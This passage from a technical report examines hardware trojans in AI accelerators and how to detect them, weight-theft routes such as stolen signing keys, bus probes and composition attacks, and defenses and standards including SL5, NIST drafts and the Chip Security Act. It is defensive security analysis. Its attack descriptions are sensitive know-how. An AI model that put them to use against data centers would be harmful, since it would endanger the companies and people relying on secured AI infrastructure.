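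A trojan that does send data out could also be hard to stop. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. These limits work well against the theft of terabytes, but a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, and a thief who already has a copy of the encrypted weights needs only the key to decrypt them.

The H100 protects the weights in its HBM with access controls alone, so a trojan might need to change only one bit to open that memory, as the A2 trojan did. The CPU's isolation would still protect any data that the virtual machine had not shared with the GPU.

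Encryption does not detect whether a GPU calculated a result correctly. The GPU adds its integrity tag after the calculation, so the tag shows only that nobody changed the result afterward. During training, GPUs constantly combine their results, and errors from one chip can spread to the whole model.

A trojan that shuts chips down would do the most immediate damage, because every chip made from the same masks would contain it. Cutting a cluster off from outside networks would block a trigger sent as a message, but not a trigger based on a counter inside the chip.

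### The search for a real case

There is no publicly confirmed case of a factory inserting a trojan into a commercial chip. Becker and colleagues knew of none in 2014, and Amgain and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that such incidents had not been widely observed in AI accelerators, though they cite documented backdoors in military-grade FPGAs and secure boot modules. In the best-known FPGA case, which Cambridge researchers reported in 2012, the chip's designer had added the hidden access and described it as a factory test facility. This case is a good reason to distrust closed designs, but it is not evidence of sabotage at a fab.

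The most famous allegation came in October 2018, when Bloomberg Businessweek, citing 17 unnamed sources, reported that Chinese operatives had planted tiny chips on Supermicro server boards at subcontractors' factories. It said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued detailed denials, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. An outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware on the boards it tested. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer one in 2021, which Supermicro also disputed.

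Nobody has publicly produced one of the chips in eight years, which counts heavily against the story, although intelligence agencies might have reasons to keep such a find secret. Joe FitzPatrick, who later reviewed Eclypsium's demonstration for CNN, was one of the few people Bloomberg named in the 2018 article. He said afterward that the scheme made little sense to him because there were easier ways to get the same access. Even if the story is true, it describes an extra part on a board, which a buyer can find far more easily than altered circuits inside a chip.

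Better-documented cases involve simpler methods. Becker and colleagues mention VisionTech, a chip broker charged in 2010 with selling counterfeit chips for profit. Many of the chips were meant for uses such as train brakes and missile control. A US National Security Agency document that Edward Snowden leaked describes staff intercepting network equipment in transit, installing implants and sending it on to the customer.

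The lack of confirmed trojans is at least some evidence that such attacks are rare, since a widespread campaign would have had many chances to be discovered. This evidence is weaker than it would be for most crimes, because a good trojan leaves few signs and few buyers look for one.

### Easier ways in

The cost of designing a trojan is not the main obstacle, since five academics built A2. The attacker also needs access to the right files or masks, enough knowledge of an unfamiliar layout, and patience while the chips are manufactured, packaged and delivered. The comparison below is rough because it is based on how the attacks work, not on records of real ones.

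| Route | What the attacker needs | Time before it is useful | How it might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan in the masks | Design files and knowledge of the layout | Months to years | Any one of the chips could expose it |
| Stolen firmware signing key | Access to the manufacturer's key store | As soon as the attacker can install firmware | An unknown hash in an attestation |
| Copied device secrets | A worker at the provisioning plant | Once a copied identity is certified | One identity in two places |
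| Bus probe on a server's memory | A bribed technician and $50 to $1,000 of equipment | Hours to days | A colleague, or the technician |

A hardware trojan is usually a poor way to steal model weights, because a saboteur at the fab cannot easily control which customers receive the altered chips and cannot correct a mistake once the masks are made. It is easier to reach a chosen target with a signing key, which lets a thief adapt the firmware to that target, or by bribing a technician who already has physical access to the server.

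The attackers that Thiergart and colleagues plan for could afford a trojan, since they have about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They would still have reason to try cheaper attacks first, and would turn to a trojan mainly if good security had blocked those.

Sabotage in a future crisis is a stronger motive. A government that wanted the ability to disable a rival's AI clusters could accept a delay of years and would not mind the trojan being in every chip. The tampering would also be harder to fix than a stolen key, which the manufacturer can revoke, or bad firmware, which it can patch. The owner of an altered chip can only replace it, and during a war or an embargo there may be no replacements to buy.

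## Detecting altered chips and limiting the harm they can do

A buyer who suspects that a chip's circuits have been altered can measure how the chip behaves or take pictures of its insides. Both methods use equipment outside the chip, so a trojan that falsifies attestation does not automatically defeat them. But quick tests miss small changes, and pictures sharp enough to show single logic cells take days and usually destroy the chip.

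| Method | Finest detail | Speed | Does the chip survive? | What the tester compares it with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional and scan tests | No image | Fast enough for every chip | Yes | The designer's test patterns |
| Power, radio and timing tests | No image | Fast enough to screen many chips | Yes | Usually a chip known to be good |
| Electron microscope | A few nanometers | 23 to 53 hours for 1 to 2 mm² | No | The layout |
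| X-rays from a synchrotron | 4 nanometers | 12.5 hours for 0.002 mm² | Rarely | The layout |
| X-rays in an ordinary laboratory | 75 to 80 nanometers | 10 hours for 1,200 cubic micrometers | No | The layout |
| Infrared light through the back | About 1 micrometer | Seconds per mm² | Yes | The layout or a reference image |

The speeds come from separate experiments on different chips, so they are only a rough guide. A synchrotron is a building-sized machine that produces intense X-rays from fast-moving electrons.

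### Electrical and timing tests

Factories test almost every chip through a scan chain, an extra path that links the chip's registers in a row. The tester shifts in a pattern of bits, lets the logic run and shifts out the result. Hardware engineer Andrew Huang explains in *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, on his blog bunniestudios, that scan testing is good at finding accidental defects but bad at finding sabotage. An altered circuit can detect a scan and behave correctly until it ends. Manufacturers also keep the test patterns secret and often disable the scan chain before selling the chip.

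Testing the chip's ordinary functions can also miss a trojan. If the trojan waits for one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

Becker and colleagues' random-number trojan passed the generator's self-test because the attacker knew the test patterns and could design the trojan to pass. In *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*, Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues (2015) propose choosing the patterns after manufacture. The user or a trusted company programs a secret key into the finished chip, and both the patterns and the expected checksum depend on it. The attacker can no longer design the trojan around known patterns, and a faulty generator has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of producing the right checksum. This works only if the fab has not altered the test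 circuit too.

A trojan also has physical side effects, because its transistors draw power and its connection to a wire slightly slows the signal. A tester can measure a signal's timing by raising the clock frequency until a calculation fails. If a signal needs 0.8 nanoseconds, the calculation should work up to 1.25 gigahertz, and a failure at a lower frequency suggests that something has slowed the signal. *LASCA* (2020) uses this kind of test without a reference chip.

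Unaltered chips also differ from one another, because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform. *LIB-TRAP* (2026) notes that this variation makes it hard to decide how much delay is suspicious. The A2 trojan's trigger delayed one signal by 0.03% of a clock cycle, which a tester could easily mistake for normal variation. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) notes that noise is also a problem and that a suspicious reading rarely shows where the chip was changed.

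Dubrova and colleagues cite earlier work showing that these measurements typically miss any trojan smaller than about a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design. On a chip with 100 billion transistors, they could miss a trojan of several million transistors, far more than the 896 transistors changed by Becker and colleagues' trojan in a random-number generator.

Most tests for altered chips compare the suspect chip with a "golden" chip that the tester knows is good. If a saboteur changed the masks, no golden chip exists. According to *COVERT* (2026), existing detection methods need a clean reference design, access to the inside of the design, or permission to change it. The buyer of a finished GPU normally has none of these.

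Some newer methods don't need a reference. Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, measured the radio emissions of encryption circuits with four different trojans and could clearly separate circuits with an active trojan from clean ones. However, the trojan must activate during the test, which a well-designed trigger prevents.

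*A Siamese deep learning framework for efficient hardware Trojan detection* (Nasr, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) reports an accuracy of 86.78% using recordings of power use. Trojans are probably rare, so most of the chips flagged at that accuracy would be good. Suppose 10 chips in a shipment of 10,000 are altered and the method is equally accurate on good and bad chips. It would flag about 9 of the altered chips along with 1,321 good ones.

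False alarms matter less if a more thorough examination follows. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) propose power measurements as a middle step between basic functional tests and laboratory examinations that take days to weeks per device. Their software learns the normal power use of untampered chips and flags anything unusual. They tested it on simple microcontrollers, so it is unclear how well it would work on a GPU, where far more activity could hide a trojan.

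### The Puschner study

Puschner, Moos and colleagues presented the best public test of chip imaging in 2023, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. Moos had designed four chips for his doctoral research, so the team had both the layouts and the manufactured chips. They could not add trojans to finished chips, so Moos altered the layouts instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The other researchers then had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

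In each comparison, the chip had four logic cells where the layout showed only filler, and six logic cells whose type differed from the layout. The searchers ground and etched away the silicon from the back of the chip and photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software joined the images, aligned them with the layout and cropped out the image of each cell. It then checked the filler areas for logic and compared every logic cell with a model of its expected type.

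The four chips came from different process generations, which the industry names in nanometers. Smaller numbers mean smaller and more tightly packed transistors.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
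| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes. They also raised 517 false alarms, about 0.015% of the 3.4 million cells, which is few enough for a person to check by eye. The three misses are more worrying because they were all replaced cells on the most advanced chip. At 28 nanometers, one speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. According to Ruhr University Bochum, the researchers hope that a clean room, a better microscope and improved software would find these changes too.

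Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images in 2026. They compared the positions of vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and found all 40 changes. Their method raised fewer false alarms than the original on every chip except the 65-nanometer one.

But Puschner and colleagues had replaced cells at random, and a saboteur would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells in the 28-nanometer library that do different things but have identical via patterns. The 90- and 40-nanometer libraries had one such pair each. A sharper microscope would not help much, since even a perfect image would show the same pattern for both cells in a pair. The 28-nanometer cells also looked more alike in general, and the researchers expect the problem to grow as transistors shrink. They had only one library from each generation, so that trend is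 uncertain.

The designer can largely prevent these swaps by not using the look-alike cells. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded nine cell types from their 28-nanometer design, its area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A saboteur could still insert the excluded types, but they would no longer resemble any cell that belongs there. These increases are small enough that any designer of a security chip should exclude the look-alike cells, though a buyer cannot make this change after the chip is made.

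Changes to the doping are still very hard to see. Dubrova and colleagues write that detecting them requires imaging the layer where wires meet transistors, which costs about 16 times as much as imaging a wiring layer. The Puschner study also used images of only the lowest layer, so it would have missed a change made entirely in the wiring above.

An accelerator is much larger than these chips. The H100's processor die covers about 800 mm². At the speed of the 28-nanometer test, one microscope would need about 3.4 years to image the die, and its smaller transistors would require sharper images. A laboratory could instead examine only the part that contains the root of trust, perhaps in a few days, but it would then miss a trojan in the multipliers or memory controls. The laboratory would also need Nvidia's layout, so for now Nvidia could use this method to check its factory's work, but customers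 could not use it to check Nvidia's.

### X-rays and infrared light

X-rays can show the inside of a chip with its layers intact. A computer combines views from many angles into a three-dimensional image, as in a hospital CT scan. In 2024 researchers in Switzerland reached a resolution of 4 nanometers, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. That is fine enough to show the connections between transistors in a modern chip.

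The researchers cut a sample less than 5 micrometers wide out of the chip. Collecting the data took 40 hours, though a synchrotron upgrade could in theory reduce that to one, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). The institute has also scanned a flat 16-nanometer chip without cutting out a piece, at a resolution of 18.9 nanometers.

X-ray scans are much too slow for a whole accelerator. In *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging*, a synchrotron scan of a piece measuring 25 by 93 micrometers took 12.5 hours. The first stage of processing took another 362 hours on eight GPUs. At that scanning speed, an 800 mm² die would take nearly 500 years, and a machine 100 times faster would still need about five.

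Equipment that fits in a laboratory is easier to access but gives blurrier images. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometers of a 130-nanometer chip in just over ten hours, and estimate that two hours would have been enough. Their earlier detector took 240 hours. They had to thin the chip and coat it with platinum, so it could not go back into use. They write that the industry has no great option for quick, nondestructive in-house imaging at resolutions below 500 nanometers. *BeST* (2026) also used a thinned chip, scanning one region of a 40-nanometer microcontroller at a synchrotron in Hamburg.

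Infrared imaging is the best candidate for checking the actual chip a buyer will use. Silicon is transparent to light with a wavelength of about 1,000 nanometers or more, so a slightly modified digital camera can photograph the circuits through the back of the die. Huang (2023) introduced this method as IRIS. Huang's automated machine scans a chip-sized area in minutes. A conventional infrared microscope would take several hours to tens of days, according to *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016).

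The wavelength limits the detail IRIS can capture, so it cannot show individual wires. On a 130-nanometer chip, it can probably count every gate, and on a 22-nanometer chip it can rule out more than a couple of dozen extra flip-flops. On either chip, it shows the number of processor cores and the amount of memory, which is enough to expose most counterfeits.

Huang therefore wants to combine IRIS with scan tests. A trojan that evades a scan test needs extra gates to recognize the test and produce the answers an unaltered chip would give, and IRIS limits how many extra gates could be present. For the most advanced chips, he suggests making the scan so complicated that evading it would take hundreds of gates. IRIS images would not reveal Dorschel and colleagues' cell swaps, but a good scan test should, because the swaps have no trigger. The combined method depends on chipmakers releasing their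 test patterns and leaving the back of the die visible and polished. In an HBM stack, the top die would probably hide the ones below it.

### How many chips to open

If a test destroys the chip, a buyer can use it only on a sample. Suppose a share f of a large shipment is altered, and the buyer picks n chips at random. Each pick misses the altered chips with probability 1 − f, so the chance of catching at least one is

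P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share altered | Chips opened | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.01% | 300 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 95% |

These figures assume a perfect test. A test that recognizes an altered chip only half the time in effect halves f, so with 1% of chips altered and 300 opened, the chance of detection falls from 95% to 78%. If the alteration is a swap between two cells that look identical, the chance is zero however many chips the buyer opens.

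Sampling works well against a trojan in the masks, because every chip made from them has it and opening one is enough. Several buyers could share the cost and the result. Sampling is much less likely to catch a saboteur who alters a few chips for one customer. If one GPU in an order of 10,000 is altered and each GPU costs $30,000, opening 300 of them costs $9 million and still leaves a 97% chance of missing the altered one.

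Sampling after delivery can also make altered chips easier to find than sampling at the factory. If a saboteur alters 10 packages out of 100,000 and sends them all to one customer in a batch of 1,000, they make up 0.01% of the packages at the factory but 1% of those in the customer's warehouse. The customer should therefore choose chips at random after delivery, and the supplier should not learn in advance which ones.

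A cheap test on every unit is more useful against targeted tampering than a detailed examination of a few. Infrared images could reveal a swapped die, and an ordinary X-ray of the package could reveal an added part. Huang also argues that a credible chance of being caught discourages attackers from investing in trojans. This argument applies best to trojans in the masks, because a single discovery would expose every chip made from them.

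### A home-made root of trust beside a foreign accelerator

Since no test can clear every chip, a buyer can also design the system to limit the harm from one bad chip. One approach is to make the most sensitive part, the root of trust, domestically. It doesn't need the fastest transistors. Huang writes that a carefully designed 22- or 28-nanometer chip can run at gigahertz speeds, which is enough to store root keys and process data with them. More countries have factories for these processes than for the latest ones. OpenTitan's public design would be a natural starting point, although a domestic factory would need its own physical layout.

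Like OpenTitan's Earl Grey, the domestically made chip could guard the flash memory that holds the accelerator's firmware. Its keys would come from a domestic provisioning plant, so a worker abroad could not copy them. The chip would also be easier to inspect, because electron microscopes and infrared cameras work better on chips made with older processes.

This approach requires an extra chip, a redesigned board and the accelerator maker's cooperation. Its main weakness is that the domestically made chip cannot check the accelerator's circuits, so a trojan there could still copy or corrupt the weights.

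A trusted die inside the package could check more. *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) describes a method that relies on all the dies in a package sharing a power supply. The trusted die draws current in pulses at many frequencies and measures the tiny voltage changes that follow. Extra circuits in a neighboring die or in the interposer change this response, even if they are inactive. The method detected extra circuits in both places on an FPGA made of several dies. But it compares the response with an earlier recording from a package assumed to be good, so it would miss a trojan that was already in that package.

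### Encryption by a device from another supplier

An accelerator with an altered random-number generator could produce keys that an attacker can guess. A separate encryption device between the server and the outside network would still protect the traffic, as long as the same attacker had not compromised its supplier.

Thiergart and colleagues go further and call for two encryptors in a row, from different suppliers, on links between secure sites. This follows the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two". If each device independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, there is a 0.01% chance that both are. In practice, the suppliers may buy the same chip or use the same software library, which would make that chance higher.

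The extra devices cost money, add delay and need their own keys. They protect data only after it leaves the server, so they do not stop a bus probe inside the server. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even several encryptors can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states.

### Repeating calculations on another maker's chips

To detect wrong answers, which encryption does not prevent, a buyer can run the same calculation on two makers' chips and compare the results. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, and a third chip can show which one is at fault by majority vote. *Dynamic FPGA Detection and Protection of Hardware Trojan* (2017) mentions earlier work that ran copies of a program on several processing elements for this reason. Dubrova and colleagues note that such methods usually need a lot of extra hardware. Repeating every calculation would at least double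 an AI company's computing bill.

Repeating a random 1% of jobs takes far less computing than repeating all of them. The sampling formula for chips also applies to jobs. If a trojan corrupts 300 jobs, the company has a 95% chance of repeating at least one of them, but if the trojan corrupts a single important job, the chance is 1%.

For multiplying matrices, which is most of what an accelerator does, there is a cheaper check, known as Freivalds' algorithm. Suppose the accelerator returns C as the product of A and B. The checker picks a random list of zeros and ones, r, and tests whether

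A(Br) = Cr

If the accelerator's product C is wrong, each test with a new random vector r misses the error at most half the time, so 20 tests reduce the chance of missing it to about one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, 20 tests take at most about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the full product. A slower processor made domestically could run the tests, though moving the matrices to it would take time. The accelerator must not have access to r before it returns C.

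Rounding complicates all these comparisons. If a chip keeps four digits, (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1,000, while 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1,001. Chips from different makers add numbers in different orders, so the buyer has to accept small differences in their results. A careful saboteur could keep deliberate errors within that margin.

Cross-checking also does nothing to prevent theft. Running a confidential model on two makers' chips gives two sets of suppliers a chance to steal the weights.

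### Supplier diversity and random allocation

Buying from several makers mainly protects availability. If 60% of a company's accelerators come from one maker and a hidden counter disables them all, the company still has the other 40%. Thiergart and colleagues ask for a diverse supply base "where feasible". This adds considerable work, because engineers have to adapt and tune the software for each kind of chip, and the company has to secure two sets of firmware.

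Using chips from more than one maker can increase the risk of a leak. If two makers' chips each have a 1% chance of containing a trojan that leaks weights, a model that runs on both has about a 2% chance of being exposed. A company that wants the benefit of a second maker without that added risk can keep its most valuable model on one maker's chips and use the other's for less important work. Different brands may also share a weak point. Nvidia, AMD and Google all rely on TSMC for processor dies, and only a few companies make HBM.

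Random allocation makes it harder for a saboteur at the factory to target a particular task. The buyer mixes chips from different deliveries and randomly chooses which ones will hold the most sensitive model, so the saboteur cannot know where an altered chip will end up. If 10 chips out of 10,000 are altered, a model that runs on 8 randomly chosen chips has about a 0.8% chance of using at least one altered chip. This requires little more than some record keeping and, if the buyer moves hardware, labor.

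The benefit of random allocation disappears as the job grows. A job on 1,000 of those chips has about a 65% chance of including an altered one, and a training run on all 10,000 is certain to. Random allocation also doesn't protect against a trojan in the masks, and the choice is no longer random if an attacker has taken over the software that assigns jobs.

### A network with no way out

A trojan that copies weights still has to get them to the attacker. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the most valuable models on a network with no outside connections. A "weight enclave" within this network holds the machines that handle the weights and runs only software the company has tested and signed. The physical limit on outgoing bandwidth mentioned earlier applies at the enclave's edge, in case every other protection fails.

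At 10 kilobytes per second, sending out one terabyte would take more than three years, but that rate is still enough for a few thousand words of text per second. The isolation has to cover every route, and IAPS warns that attackers can use management networks and covert channels as well as the main network. Thiergart and colleagues therefore also ask for shielded racks, which block radio signals. Isolation does not prevent a counter inside the chip from shutting it down, or an employee from taking a key off site.

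This arrangement is very inconvenient. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and any data above the bandwidth limit has to leave on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training one model across several sites may become infeasible, and speculate that sites could exchange updates by disk once a day. A company could accept these restrictions more easily for internal research than for a service with millions of users, because every answer to those users has to leave over the limited connection.

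Isolation also requires control of the building, so a company that sends its model weights to a customer's data center must rely on the customer to cut the cables and limit the links.

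## What standards and laws ask of accelerators, and what current chips provide

A company that orders thousands of accelerators can write security features into the purchase contract, but it first has to decide which attackers the chips must withstand. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels (SL) by the strongest attackers a system at each level can probably stop.

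| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their rough time and budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking organizations | A year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the same organizations | Years, up to $1 billion |

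The equipment for a bus-probe attack fits an SL1 budget, but an amateur rarely has the necessary skill or access to the server.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that began work in March 2025 with security staff from AI companies, data center operators and government specialists. The group wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. It is planning mainly for a company that is close to fully automating its AI research and so gets much of a model's value from using it internally.

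The March 2026 draft concentrates on measures that take years to arrange. These include chip features, because engineers have to add them before tapeout, when they send the finished design to the fab. A buyer who asks for a feature after that has to wait for a later chip.

### The draft SL5 requirements

Most of the requirements are meant to keep weights safe even if an attacker controls the server's CPU and all its software:

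- The accelerator has a built-in root of trust, with its own identity and a key store that the CPU cannot read.
- It accepts only firmware with the manufacturer's signature. It also checks the signature on every other program, including small ones that do a single operation such as multiplying two matrices.
- It decides which parts of its memory the CPU can reach, and an administrator with full control of the server cannot override that decision.
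- It encrypts all traffic to other accelerators.
- It can attest its identity and firmware to a remote party. Accelerators also check one another before exchanging data, without relying on the CPU.
- It has tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including the processor cores and memory. It may erase its secrets if it detects an attack.

The accelerator must also cut off the CPU's access to a region of memory before decrypting anything there, and must finish encrypting the results before restoring access. Otherwise, the CPU could read the unencrypted data.

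Checking each program's signature does not prevent what Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack, in which an attacker runs approved programs in a harmful sequence. For example, one program might copy weights into a buffer for a backup, and another might send the buffer's contents to the CPU. Each is harmless in its normal place, but an attacker who runs the second right after the first receives the weights.

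The draft suggests two defenses. The accelerator's firmware could accept tasks only in an approved order. Or the company could merge many small programs into a few large ones, known as fused kernels, and verify that they cannot leak data alone or in combination. Fused kernels need no help from the chipmaker but may complicate the software. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either defense is practical for work such as training and fine-tuning.

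The draft calls for the buyer to test a sample of the accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests check that the CPU cannot read protected memory, that the attestations are valid and that the firmware check rejects unsigned code. They would expose a missing security feature or an always-active trojan that disables one, but would miss a trojan that waits for a trigger. The draft also calls for physical inspection with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, before first use and periodically afterward.

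### Few suppliers and a factory backdoor

Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to have several suppliers for critical components. Where the market does not allow that, they tell buyers to "apply compensating supply chain risk mitigations". They refer to NIST's supply-chain guidance, SP 800-161, for details and do not list the mitigations at that point.

Other requirements in the draft could fill the gap. The buyer can put security terms in its contracts, make the supplier pass them on to subcontractors, and examine companies four or five steps up the chain. It can also keep an inventory of suppliers, assess them continuously, and require background checks on the engineers who develop critical parts. According to the draft, the US government's Trusted Foundry program is useful for some components, but a private company can use it only when working on a government contract.

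These measures make tampering riskier for anyone who attempts it. They don't provide an alternative if the supply of chips stops, so they don't give availability the comparable protection that NIST expects of a compensating control.

In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing "can install hardware backdoors that bypass all other security mechanisms". They ask chip providers to use anti-tamper technology during design, manufacturing and integration, so the buyer still has to rely on the companies whose factories it is worried about.

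### How Nvidia's chips compare

Thiergart and colleagues name Nvidia's Blackwell as one commercial accelerator that falls short of SL5. The table combines their assessment with what Nvidia and outside researchers have published about Blackwell's protections.

| SL5 requirement | Does Blackwell meet it? | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in root of trust and signed firmware | Largely | The firmware is closed, so outsiders cannot review the checks |
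| Remote attestation | Yes | It depends on Nvidia's certificates and expected values |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Yes, over NVLink | The older Hopper generation does not encrypt them |
| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls | Partly | It depends on the CPU's TEE |
| Signature checks on all programs | Partly | These also depend on the CPU's TEE |
| Defense against composition attacks | No | Approved operations can be harmful in combination |
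| Tamper protection for cores and memory | Not to the SL5 standard | Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks |

The dependence on the CPU is the most serious gap for a company that sends its weights to someone else's data center. TEE.fail showed that this dependence lets an attacker misuse a genuine GPU attestation without exploiting any flaw in the GPU.

AMD, Google and Amazon have described parts of their protection in general terms. AMD's SEV-SNP does not by itself protect the memory of an AMD accelerator in the same server. Amazon announced in 2024 that it planned to extend its encrypted data path to its Trainium2 accelerator. In 2025 Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on TPUs in an environment that Google says even it cannot look into. A buyer cannot tell from these descriptions who controls the accelerator's memory or whether the accelerator checks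 each program, and so would have to ask each maker about the SL5 requirements.

Google and Amazon also mainly rent out their accelerators through their own clouds. When a customer rents an Nvidia GPU from a cloud provider, Nvidia vouches for a chip that another company operates, whereas Google designs, certifies and operates its TPUs itself. An attestation can still protect a TPU customer against a rogue employee or an intruder, but it offers little protection against Google itself.

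### Ascend-CC, a design that does not trust the CPU

Dhar and colleagues at Huawei proposed a different arrangement in *Ascend-CC* (2024). It is a research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators that removes the CPU from the trusted computing base. The CPU still moves data around, but it never holds the key:

1. The owners encrypt the model, the input data and the programs that will process them, using keys available to the accelerator but not to the CPU.
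2. The CPU copies the encrypted material into the accelerator's memory and hands over control of that memory.
3. The accelerator blocks the CPU's access, decrypts the material and runs the model.
4. It encrypts the answer and then lets the CPU collect it.

The accelerator's firmware also attests the sequence of tasks, which is why Thiergart and colleagues consider the design promising against composition attacks.

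Dhar and colleagues tested their design with the language models Llama 2 and Llama 3. They report that it added minimal overhead and required no changes to the AI software. Low overhead is plausible because, as on Nvidia's GPUs, little data crosses the boundary once the weights are loaded. However, they were evaluating their own system, and the overhead may be higher for a large model that constantly exchanges data among many accelerators than for a model on one.

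With this design, a bus probe on the CPU's memory would record only encrypted weights, and a forged CPU attestation would not help an attacker get a key. But the owner of the weights relies entirely on the accelerator, which suits someone who trusts the accelerator's factory more than the data center's operator. For a buyer who worries mainly about the factory, the design removes the risk from the CPU but not the larger risk from the accelerator.

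### What NIST and the defense act ask for

In their NIST draft, SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson list hardware roots of trust and confidential computing as possible solutions, but set no detailed requirements for accelerators. They also recommend checking every user and device continuously, monitoring how people use data and models, and requiring human approval for critical actions. They describe a root of trust as effective against "hardware and firmware attacks", but their example is an attack on start-up firmware, which supports the claim only for firmware.

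The draft covers only the computing environment, although it lists tampered hardware among the threats. NIST plans to deal with the supply chain in a related project. Guo and Tomlinson also propose "verification by design", in which a data center would continuously produce test and compliance results that it could show to users and exporters. The public could comment on the draft until September 25, 2026.

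In *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a second NIST draft (IR 8320E), Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026) give a working example in which an AI model is encrypted and its key is released only to a confidential virtual machine that passes attestation. They suggest that the owner's policy require an approved version of the model, up-to-date TEE firmware and verified hardware.

The system checks the key request twice. The virtual machine sends its evidence to Intel's attestation service, receives a signed token and passes it to a key broker. If the token satisfies the broker's policy, the broker requests the key from a separate key management system, which applies its own policy. An attacker who loosens the broker's policy therefore still has to satisfy the key management system's policy.

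The example is less useful for checking accelerators because it uses an Intel CPU on Microsoft's Azure cloud and does not attest a GPU. Intel also supplies the attestation service and the broker, and Knoll works for Intel, though Bartock and colleagues stress that theirs is only one possible approach. They take shortcuts that would be unsafe in a real service, such as not checking the broker's certificate. They also keep passwords in an unencrypted file, which they advise others not to do.

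Bartock and colleagues limit several of their security claims to a "patched, attested platform". That condition makes sense against software attacks, but the TEE.fail bus probe worked on a patched, attested server.

Neither draft binds private companies. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 has more force because it applies to companies that develop or host AI for the US Department of Defense. It requires the department to create a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys, and to include them in its contracts. The framework must address insider threats, tampering, the theft of AI systems, and supply-chain threats such as counterfeit parts. Congress left the technical details to the department, so the section itself does not require a root of trust or confidential computing.

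### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would regulate exported chips more directly, though it is meant to stop smuggling to China, not to protect buyers from tampering. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

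One way to check location uses the same identity key as attestation. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. If the reply takes time t and signals travel at speed v, the chip's distance d from the server can be at most

d = v × t / 2

Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second. If a GPU that is supposed to be in Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometers away. Delays from network equipment and signing make this limit looser. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

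The method assumes that only one device has the key. If a worker copied the GPU's key during provisioning, an ordinary computer in Malaysia could answer while the real GPU ran in China. A copied key that lets an impostor obtain model weights would therefore also undermine export enforcement.

Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the bill allows inspections and sworn statements as alternatives to the signal method. The signal method is the hardest of the three to evade, and a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found it the cheapest.

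Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. That same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet the requirements but never put anything in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

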